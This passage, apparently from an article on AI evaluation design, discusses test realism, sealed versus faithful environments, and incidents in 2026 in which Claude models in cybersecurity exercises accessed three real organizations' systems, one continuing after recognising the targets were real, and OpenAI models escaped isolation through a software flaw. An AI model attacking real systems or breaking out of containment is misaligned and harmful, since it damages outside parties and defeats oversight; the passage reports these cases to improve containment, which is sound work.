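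Researchers can also make the tests more realistic. Petri, an auditing program in which one language model sets up situations for another, scores each step for realism and requests a revision if the score is too low. Other researchers give the auditing model the system prompts and tool definitions of a real product. A third method takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next response. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports that this brings the model's awareness of being tested close to its level in real use. However, the recorded conversation can be used only until the new model does something the old one didn't. If the new model deletes a file that the old one kept, researchers have to simulate everything that follows, just as with recorded traffic.

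An artificial test can hide the danger an agent poses, but it can also exaggerate it by pushing the agent into behavior that its real work would rarely provoke. In tests of Google's Gemini agents, more realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misbehavior reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

### Faithful and sealed

An environment is sealed if nothing the agent does inside it can affect anything outside. A physics engine is sealed by default, because a simulated drone's actions change only the simulation. A software agent sends the same commands in a test as in real work, and often only the isolation around the test keeps those commands from reaching a real target. Developers therefore have to check separately that an environment is sealed and that it is faithful, because it can be one without the other.

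| Environment | What it can get wrong | What keeps it sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model plays the tools | Side effects, stored state, which calls succeed | No real tool runs |
| Small program for each tool | Dangers the designers left out | The program changes only its own data |
| Real software in a container | Other users, realistic data, outside services | Every route out must be closed |
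| Learned web model | Unfamiliar pages, effects on the server | The pages are only predictions |
| Live service | Little, except that the agent may still recognise a test | Nothing |

In July 2026, Anthropic found that environments used in its cybersecurity evaluations were not isolated from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which models try to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional network. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments.

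The first incident occurred in April, but the error went unnoticed until late July, when Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI and found all three incidents. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

The false statement about the internet also led the models to treat real systems as part of a test and attack them. This differs from evaluation awareness, in which an agent recognises a test and behaves better. The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed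 the year 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that these were three separate incidents, not a controlled comparison.

OpenAI's models were in an isolated environment but escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and reached systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's assumption, by contrast, was wrong from the start, and a simple check could have disproved it. The claim that an environment is isolated is a safety claim based on a model of that environment, and an agent that searches hard for a solution may find an event that this model leaves out.

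### Realism against isolation

Live connections make a test more faithful because the agent meets real websites and error messages, but each connection also gives the agent a way to do harm. If the test looks exactly like the real world, an agent that strays outside it also has fewer clues that it has left. Anthropic points out that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic appearance is not clear evidence that a target is real.

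This conflict especially affects safety tests. Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring used in its public products to measure what the underlying models could do. It says that those safeguards would have blocked the behavior, and that running without them is safe only if the environment is properly contained.

One compromise is to contact the real service only before the test. Wang and colleagues recorded calls to Lark from test accounts, then gave the agents under test only an offline copy. This keeps much of the realism of a live connection, but the copy lacks anything missing from the recordings and goes out of date when the service changes. If a test needs a live connection, developers can restrict it to a few addresses and use accounts that control nothing of value.

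Evaluators can also tell the agent the truth about its situation. Anthropic thinks the incidents would probably not have happened if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But a list of permitted targets also tells the agent that it is in an exercise, which makes its conduct a worse guide to how it behaves elsewhere. This matters less in capability tests, which measure what the agent can do rather than what it would choose to do.

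Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it first saw signs of internet access. It has since promised wider monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on suppliers, and it planned an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It also wants test environments to meet the same security standards as any other system its models run in. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, also reports a temporary halt in training and organizational changes. At the end of August, Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. Anthropic has called for the field to discuss how much internet access a realistic test should have, which remains unsettled.

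Before each run, a script on the test machine can try to contact an outside server, and the run can start only if every attempt fails. This check would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but not the unknown flaw in OpenAI's. Guarding against that flaw required a second barrier and an alarm that stops the run at the first unexpected outgoing connection.
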